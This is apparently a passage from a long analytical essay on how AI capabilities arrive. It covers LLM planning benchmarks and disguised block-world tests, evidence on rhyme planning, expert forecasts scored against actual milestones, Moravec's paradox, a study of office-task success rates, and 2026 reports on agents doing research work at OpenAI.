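o1-preview was still unreliable. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. It was also expensive, at about $42 per 100 problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

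### Results from 2025 and 2026

Planning problems with five blocks are no longer much of a challenge for language models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a disguised version by replacing every name with a random string. They checked the plans with a program and compared the models with the winners of the most recent International Planning Competition, held in 2023.

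| Solver | Ordinary problems solved, out of 360 | Disguised problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. But the models did better on some tasks than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23 on making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten, but only 16 to its 31 on a resource-management task called Rovers. The classical planners needed far less computing power, since each ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

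Current models still differ widely on PlanBench's own disguised blocks problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 97% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 33% for GPT-5.4. These scores are less certain than the others because a language model graded the plans. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into a formal language and passed them to a classical planner, the score rose to 100%. GPT-5.4 could evidently describe the problems correctly, so it probably had trouble finding the plans.

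### What ended the delay

A larger model still failed almost all the disguised block problems. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. Without a worked example, it solved 63% of the ordinary block problems, compared with 34% for the smaller model. On the disguised problems, it solved five out of 600, and the smaller model solved none.

Comparing two models of the same size gives better evidence about training. Alibaba built QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B by adding reinforcement learning on reasoning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave both models 300 four-block problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 21% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones, while QwQ-32B solved 96% and 35%.

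QwQ-32B also wrote much more before answering, using about 16,000 tokens (very roughly 12,000 words) on a typical disguised problem, compared with about 1,400 tokens for the older Qwen2.5-32B. To separate the effects of training and length, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B the reasoning QwQ-32B had written and recorded the internal activity of both models. As the reasoning went on, both models came to represent a disguised action such as "attack" by its role in the puzzle, whatever name the puzzle used for it. Qwen2.5-32B did this only slightly more slowly.

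The researchers also took these later representations from successful attempts and inserted them into QwQ-32B near the start of new problems. Its accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%, so the representations seem to help produce the right answer.

This looks like an overhang, because the older model could already adapt to the strange vocabulary but didn't produce the long reasoning needed to use that ability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) expresses a similar idea in its title.

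Length alone doesn't explain the improvement either. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model wrote about 8,500 tokens per disguised problem but solved only 8%. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model asked to think step by step, solved 18% with fewer than 4,000 tokens per problem.

Reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning by letting it try alternatives. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues from theory that a model trained only to copy good plans learns misleading associations between steps that often occur together. A model that explores can find out which steps lead to the goal. But the basic form of reinforcement learning makes the model's solutions less varied. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 worked somewhat like AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of board moves, but OpenAI had not published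 the details.

The most likely explanation is therefore that reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of longer thinking. General progress seems to have helped too, since GPT-4.1 scored 18%. But GPT-4.1 still solved none of Corrêa's disguised problems, even though it came out seven months after o1-preview. Corrêa and colleagues also think training for reasoning probably accounts for GPT-5's much higher score.

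Nobody could have predicted this date from the order in which models learn skills during pretraining. That order might have shown that planning comes after copying and simple logic, but the disguised problems would have remained among the skills that no model had learned. The wait ended when OpenAI changed how it trained its models, so the date might have been different if the company had made that change at another time.

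### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models may have planned over shorter distances well before they could solve these puzzles. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Its researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

In one example, the first line ended with "grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intended ending had affected the words leading up to it. In another test, on 25 poems, they inserted internal activity representing a new word, "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with that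 word 70% of the time. They found signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some cases.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from *backward planning*, in which that representation changes the words leading up to the later word.

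Researchers first measured how a model's internal activity differed between lines that set up one rhyme and lines that set up another. Adding that difference to the model's activity at the end of a first line usually changed the rhyme in the second. For example, Gemma 2 9B had written a line about soaring "where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead.

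Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the final rhyming word, then asking the model to complete the remaining text. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards it. The tests included models from the Llama 3.1 family, the largest of which had failed 96% of PlanBench's disguised problems.

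Other researchers have found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models and first tested whether they could plan one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, although the middle-sized models had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism.

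In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models often represented the rhyme early, but this had little effect on the words leading up to it. Forward planning therefore seems to develop before backward planning. The models also used different mechanisms for "an accountant" and for rhymes, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models acquire planning piece by piece, starting with the cases common in their training text.

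They also suggest why pretraining might produce so little planning. A model learning from existing text always sees the correct previous word, so if it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an" and the mistake has no further consequences. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own choice, so it may be under more pressure to plan. They didn't test this, but it fits what happened with o1.

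*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that information about a coming rhyme can be present in a model without being used. The rhyme was easier to read from the activity at the line break in larger models. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but had almost no effect on any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, much as a person can find a rhyme by looking back at the previous line when it is due.

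There is good evidence that some models prepare for a word several words ahead, but the evidence is mixed on how many models do this and how they do it. Planning a rhyme eight words ahead is a much smaller problem than making a plan with 16 dependent steps, and both are much smaller than choosing a research programme. Because "planning" covers all of these tasks, it has no single place in an order of capabilities.

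### Do models retrieve plans or make them?

Kambhampati has argued that ordinary language models don't plan at all. He thinks they perform *approximate retrieval*, assembling an answer from patterns in text they have already seen. His group's strongest evidence is the disguised test. A system that worked from the rules should be able to "attack" an object as easily as pick up a block, and GPT-4 could not. GPT-4 also did no better on problems with shorter solutions, which should be easier for a system that was really searching for a plan.

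He has also made a more general argument, which Maar and colleagues quote. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. Some planning problems need far more searching than others, so he concludes that the model can't be reasoning through them properly.

Maar and colleagues reply that models may still use simple, approximate planning, as people do when they speak. Finding a rhyme does not take an exhaustive search. Reasoning models can also write more tokens when a problem is harder, which increases the total computation even though the amount per token stays fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on Corrêa's disguised problems than on the ordinary ones.

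Kambhampati's group accepted part of this in 2024, when it described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" and treated it as a new kind of model. Retrieval is a poor explanation for later results from the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 solutions when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with random characters.

Gemini may have recognised the problems despite their disguise. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight kinds from their structure alone. QwQ-32B also recognised block-stacking in one version that used random strings, and then needed only about 2,000 tokens, so its training data may have included something similar. But recognising a problem isn't enough to solve it, and on the four kinds that Gemini never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems compared with 141 ordinary ones.

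Familiar meanings still affect performance. QwQ-32B's score ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the false names used, and it did worst when those names had a strong logic of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest". Kambhampati was probably right about most models before o1, but his objection no longer applies to the best ones.

His practical advice has lasted better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) combined o1 with a separate program that checks its plans, because language models can't guarantee that a plan is correct. The combined system gives only plans that pass the check, and it solved more problems than o1 alone.

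### Changing a plan after a setback

PlanBench includes a simple test of recovery. Partway through a correct plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another, and the model must plan again from there. GPT-4 succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 34% on new problems. But the prompt included exactly what had changed, whereas an agent doing real work may first have to notice that something is wrong.

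Newer tests are closer to that situation. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) requires agents to work with a large collection of software tools, some of them unreliable, and to replan when an approach fails. It describes such replanning as a central problem that existing agent designs have not solved. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also tests recovery from failures, and notes that earlier benchmarks rarely measured it separately.

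Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a chance *q* of making a serious mistake at each step and a chance *r* of repairing it. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing *n* steps successfully is

$$\left(1-q(1-r)\right)^n$$

An agent that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and cannot recover from mistakes finishes a 200-step task only 13% of the time. If it can repair nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes 82% of the time. It would look far more capable in the second case even if its plans were no better.

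*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers about agents and long tasks, finds that models still complete such tasks less reliably than their capabilities seem to allow. The causes include accumulating errors and failures in the software that connects a model to its tools.

That software can do some of the repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's working notes and the state of its computer environment at intervals. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier point and try again, with information about what went wrong. This raised the success rates of several models on long engineering assignments. The method works only where the software can restore the environment. An agent that has already emailed a customer or ordered the wrong part can't undo the action and has to plan around it.

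## Forecast milestones: expected order and actual order

Tests of planning cover only one kind of ability, so forecasts about many kinds give a broader check on whether general systems learn things in the order people expect. The longest-running set comes from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers about roughly the same list of tasks since 2016.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. At least 24 of them gave forecasts for each of 32 milestones. The researchers combined these forecasts into a year by which each milestone had an even chance of being feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. This definition makes the forecasts hard to score, because a task may be feasible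 even if no laboratory has attempted it.

Levermore (2023) scored the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The experts' probabilities implied about nine, so they got the number roughly right, but they were less accurate about which milestones AI would reach. Text and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

The order of the experts' forecasts still contained some information. Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. When he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, though he did this only once. A simpler check, using his table, is to compare each milestone he judged met with each one he judged unmet. The experts had given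 the met milestone the earlier date in 61% of these pairs, counting equal dates as half, while guessing would give 50%. Equal dates were common because the median answer for 15 of the 32 tasks was ten years.

### Nine milestones with dates

Calculating a rank correlation requires knowing when each milestone was met, as well as whether it was. The table lists nine milestones from the 2016 survey, with the earliest well-known result that comes close to meeting each one.

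| Milestone | Forecast year | Forecast place | Result | Date | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 1 | Pluribus | July 2019 | 1 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 2024 | 2 | Whisper | September 2022 | 6 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 3 | Codex | July 2021 | 4 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 4 | Agent57 | March 2020 | 3 |
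| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 5 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 6 | WebGPT | December 2021 | 5 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 7 | NeRF | March 2020 | 2 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths competition | 2050 | 8 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | 8 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 9 | Several systems | Autumn 2026 | 9 |

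The squared differences add up to 48, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 48)/720, or 0.6. A random order would agree at least this well about one time in twenty.

Most of the agreement comes from the two mathematical milestones, which the experts put decades after everything else and which did come last. Without them the correlation falls to 0.14. The experts could tell that research mathematics is harder than a school essay, but they were poor at ordering the tasks they expected within about a decade.

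Four of the nine results came from narrow systems built for poker, Atari, speech and images. The other five came from large language models or systems built on them, and for those five the correlation between expected and actual order is 0.9. The only swap is between essays and open-ended questions, which the experts had placed a few months apart. Five milestones are very few, but this is modest evidence that people can foresee the broad order for language models when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

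Every row involves a judgement that someone could dispute:

- Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker but never entered the World Series.
- Whisper came close to professional transcribers. Microsoft had reported human-level accuracy on recorded phone calls back in October 2016, but the milestone also requires background noise and a variety of accents.
- Codex had read a huge amount of published code, whereas the milestone imagines a system that works from a specification and a few examples.
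- Agent57 outscored the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set. *Atari early*, an AI Impacts post, treats the milestone as reached, but Levermore marked it unmet.
- GPT-4 got the top mark in an advanced high-school exam in US history, which includes essays. The exam didn't test whether its essays would pass a plagiarism detector, as the milestone requires.
- People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of humans using the same web browser 56% of the time, but those humans weren't experts on each question.
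- NeRF worked from dozens of photographs instead of a short video. It also appeared only days before Agent57, so the two could easily change places.
- DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90, but it didn't work under exam conditions.
- The theorem milestone requires a system to choose its own theorems and to prove them routinely. The famous results of 2026 mostly settled questions that people had already asked, so a strict judge might say that AI hasn't reached it. It comes last either way.

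These decisions matter a good deal. If Microsoft's result counts as human-level transcription, the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

The choice of milestones matters even more, because a list of milestones already reached leaves out the late ones. The experts expected superhuman play at Angry Birds by 2019, earlier than anything else on their list. Levermore judged that AI had still not achieved it by February 2023. Adding this milestone to the table lowers the correlation to 0.43 at most.

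The experts predicted the gaps between milestones much less accurately than the order. They expected 22 years between AI showing a scene from a new angle and AI matching the best Putnam entrants, but the actual gap was under six. They expected nearly ten more years before AI could do research mathematics, and it took about one. They correctly predicted which of the last three milestones would come last, but their date for it was off by more than thirty years.

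### What researchers expected in 2023

In a later survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, after GPT-4 came out. The respondents expected AI to have at least an even chance of managing most of the 39 tasks within ten years. They put six further off:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
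| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The last task on this list came about 24 years early. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. The survey's wording allows no human help beyond the list of problems, so people might dispute whether this proof strictly qualifies. But AI was certainly helping to solve famous mathematical problems before any robot had publicly wired a new house by itself, although respondents had expected the wiring to come ten years before the mathematics.

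The respondents' forecasts didn't form a consistent order. They gave an even chance that machines would beat people at "every task" by 2047, three years before the date they gave for solving a Millennium Prize problem, even though that is itself a task. When the question concerned occupations instead of tasks, the date for full automation moved to 2116. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know why the two dates differ so much, but suggest that the framing of the questions may be responsible.

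The forecasts about research jobs bear most directly on takeoff. Respondents expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable later than the job of surgeon. They most often chose an occupation in computing or mathematics when asked to name one that would be among the last to be automated. They work in those fields, so they may know the hidden difficulties unusually well, or they may rate their own work highly. Many experts saw automated AI research as one of the final steps, whereas Good's argument and its successors depend on it coming early enough to speed up the remaining steps.

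AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, from October 2025, mentions a 2024 edition whose results were still unpublished. Delays have been a problem for other surveys too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on a recent batch of those problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but progress that the experts expected to take four years seems to have happened almost immediately.

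### Did innovators come before agents?

OpenAI has its own version of the staircase. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had described five levels to its staff:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a highly educated person.
3. Agents, which can act on a user's behalf, for several days if necessary.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
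5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI's main products reached the early levels in order. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, o1 in September 2024, and agents that could use a web browser or write software became widely available in 2025. Innovators are harder to place, because helping to invent something is an easy standard to meet. By that standard, innovators came before reasoners, because in December 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to find new results in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics about counting and arranging things.

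By a higher standard, such as solving major problems that had defeated experts, innovators arrived in autumn 2026. Besides resolving the Riemann hypothesis, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic type of logic puzzle always takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation that month, with a computer-checked proof.

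Whether reliable agents came earlier depends on what they have to do. Coding agents were doing useful work well before these results. But working reliably for several days, on ordinary jobs with ordinary interruptions, is a more demanding standard. *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of research on long tasks, found that agents still fell short of what their abilities seemed to allow. By the stricter standard, innovators (the fourth level) arrived before reliable agents (the third).

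Mathematics makes this possible because it forgives failure. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct proof. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A system that succeeds on 1% of its attempts can be excellent at mathematics, because it can make 500 attempts and keep the best one. An agent that handles a company's payroll can't do this, so the same success rate would be disastrous.

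The two levels also overlap. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. A program could check the agents' work. It would be more accurate to say that AI became a reliable agent in mathematics before it did so in most offices than to put "agents" at one point on a ladder.

### Moravec's paradox

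In 2016, experts expected AI to fold laundry by 2022 and to match the best Putnam entrants by 2050. A 1988 observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec suggests the opposite order. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at intelligence tests or draughts, but that a one-year-old's ability to see and move about was very hard, perhaps impossible, to reproduce. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of a chess robot, for which picking up the pieces is harder than choosing the winning moves.

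The usual explanation is that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but has had hardly any time to improve our ability to do algebra. People find seeing easier than algebra because their brains are extremely good at seeing and rather bad at algebra. A machine might therefore overtake people at algebra long before it can tidy a kitchen.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) applies this idea to forecasting. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. If the age of a skill predicts how hard it is to automate, the oldest human skills should be automated last. But Erdil considers the evolutionary explanation inadequate by itself, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers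 exchange information far faster than people do. He offers a fuller account of how the brain works and uses it to project which jobs AI will automate earlier, but warns that the picture is speculative.

The survey milestones give Moravec some support. By Levermore's judgement, robots missed the forecast date for laundry, and a language model then beat the Putnam date by about 24 years. Angry Birds, which is easy for a child to play, also came late, as Moravec would expect. Other milestones fit badly. High-school essays, for example, are hard for many teenagers but came later than Atari games, which a child can enjoy without lessons.

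Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's 2026 summary of his essay, the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts. A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes a milder criticism. It argues that how hard a task is for people has little to do with how hard it is for machines, and that people remember the striking mismatches. Adding two small numbers is easy for both, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but nobody calls either a paradox.

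The popular version of the paradox implies a rank correlation near −1 between human difficulty and machine difficulty, while the post implies one near 0. Erdil's own summary, that the two are at best weakly correlated, is much closer to 0. A correlation near 0 would make human difficulty nearly useless for predicting what comes next, and forecasts would have to rest on the age of a skill or some other cause.

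### Tasks with checkable answers

One such cause is how easily a developer can tell whether an AI has succeeded. A program can quickly score millions of attempts at a formal proof or a piece of code, as one did with AlphaZero's practice games. But judging a business strategy may take years, and even then nobody knows what would have happened under a different one.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil says forecasters should look at how easily a task's results can be checked, how much training data each field has, and how much computing power the human brain uses. He contrasts this approach with simply extending current trends. The article does not rank every task by how hard it is to check, but differences in that difficulty explain why mathematics moved from near the end of the 2016 and 2023 lists to near the front.

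It also explains some cases that Moravec's paradox doesn't. Legal argument and formal proof are both recent skills by evolutionary standards, so Moravec's paradox would suggest that AI should master them at about the same time. But a proof has a definite answer and a legal argument often doesn't, which is a reason to expect AI to master proofs earlier.

Checkable answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for early progress, though. AI learned to write respectable essays without any program that could mark them reliably, because the internet contains so much prose. House wiring is easy to check, since an inspector can test every socket, but each attempt takes a real house and several days. Angry Birds gives an exact score after every shot, but AI was still late to master it, most likely because of a lack of interest. A small competition does not attract as much money as coding, and *Atari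 early* notes that the contest's website cited the 2016 survey as pressure to do better.

A better rule might be that an ability arrives early if developers have either many examples of it or an easy way to score many attempts, and if they care enough to use them. This rule predicts the milestones fairly well, but partly because it is flexible enough to fit many different orders. Under this rule, the order also depends on what developers choose to work on, so a company that builds a good simulator for electricians could help AI learn to wire houses sooner.

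### The rising-tide study

All these explanations assume that abilities arrive at identifiable moments. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such moments in ordinary office work and found little sign of them.

The MIT researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and studied 6,648 of them. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

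Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Mertens and colleagues then asked how success depends on *T*, the time a person needs for the task. With *T* in minutes, their estimate for a score of at least 7 is

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} T)}}$$

This gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task, a surprisingly small drop for a tenfold increase in length.

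The flatness of the curve distinguishes a "rising tide" from a "crashing wave". In a crashing wave, a model succeeds at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fails at nearly all longer ones, so a small improvement suddenly makes a new band of tasks possible. In a rising tide, the same improvement raises success rates a little at every length. Mertens and colleagues compared leading models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024 and found that success rates had risen by about the same amount for short and long tasks. Making models larger helped most with short tasks.

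The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, the models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on the task's length. The researchers call this a fast scenario because they think progress could slow.

The same data can look much more dramatic when expressed as task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or more than four times a year. But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that each doubling raises success on a given task by only about two percentage points. If they fell ten times as steeply, the same four or five doublings would take a task from about 14% success to about 86% in a year, a crashing wave for the people who did that work.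 Earlier research on software and research tasks did find a much steeper decline, so both patterns may be real in different kinds of work.

The study is good evidence against a sudden jump across office work as a whole, but weaker evidence about individual tasks. No task had more than two examples, and only five models attempted each one, too few to show whether a particular ability appeared suddenly. Thousands of small jumps at different times would add up to a smooth average, just as Michaud's separate "quanta" of skill would add up to a smooth loss curve.

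The selection of tasks also tends to make progress look gradual. The researchers kept only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would be useful. This excluded most of the tasks that models couldn't begin to do, where a new ability would stand out most. And each model only had to write an answer to a described situation, without first spending days finding out what the client wanted.

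### A broad rise with uneven levels

AI can improve at every kind of task and still be much better at some than others. In the MIT study, success ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. Longer tasks were reliably harder for the models in about half of the job families, while length made no clear difference in the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similarly broad rise in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics scores in 2025.

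Different starting levels are enough to create an order. If success rates at legal tasks and repair paperwork both rose by nine percentage points a year from the levels in the study, repair paperwork would pass 70% within a couple of months, and legal work would pass it more than two years later. A chart of milestones would show a long gap between the two abilities, even though both improved gradually and neither depended on the other.

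The broad rise therefore doesn't rule out a predictable order. If the gaps between fields stayed the same, we could tell from today's scores which field would pass a given threshold next. But the mathematical results are a reason to doubt that the gaps will stay the same. Within three years, mathematics went from one of the last abilities on the experts' lists to one of the first to arrive, while AI agents that were good at the engineering side of AI research still chose hypotheses badly in summer 2026.

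## AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Most accounts of takeoff treat AI research as the job that matters most, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released unusually detailed evidence about how much of that research AI was doing. By autumn, AI agents were helping with a large share of the coding and experimental work, though people still chose most of the research directions. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

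### More than sixty tasks in six phases

Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI laboratory into more than 60 tasks. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, the purpose is to distinguish automating single operations from replacing a researcher. For example, an agent may fix a bug in an experiment without knowing whether the experiment was worth doing.

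In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company used Epoch's list to sort the work its researchers gave to coding agents. The tasks fall into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and look after the hardware.
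5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. At the start of the year they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

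OpenAI measured that output in tokens, which probably makes planning look rarer than it is. A decision to abandon a project may take one paragraph, while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines. Even an agent that made every decision in a laboratory would write far more code than plans, so the researchers' own judgements are better evidence about who does the planning.

### OpenAI's research intern

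In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached the intern goal. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

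This standard is fairly easy to meet, because it doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers were using the agents more and more. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can take much longer than a person to do the same task.

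Some of the benefits were ordinary. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

### Which tasks the agents could finish

In November, OpenAI updated its figures in a second *Research acceleration* report. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000 worth.

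Success varied widely with the kind of work. The figures below for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
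| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The agents didn't learn the job in the order in which researchers do it. They were more than twice as good at monitoring training runs as at launching them, which comes first. They were also better at communicating results, the last phase, than at building the infrastructure that produces them. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Inference code had the lowest success rate in the table, even though engineers can test it at least partly.

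These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. The agents then improve to 90% and 30%, so researchers give them more hard tasks, which now make up four in five. The overall rate falls to 42%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

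OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks researchers give agents may have changed as the models improved. For example, it could have shifted toward tasks that agents handle well, if researchers learned to avoid the others. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The lengths are also estimates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

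### Who had the ideas

OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's flagship models. According to an ixbt.com article, those who worked on safety and the later stages of training said that all the main ideas came from people, although AI helped implement them. Pretraining researchers developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas.

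Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist agreed but was not at all sure this advantage would last long. Staff were comparing their own work with a machine's, so they may have been too generous to themselves. Even so, they valued the agents very highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

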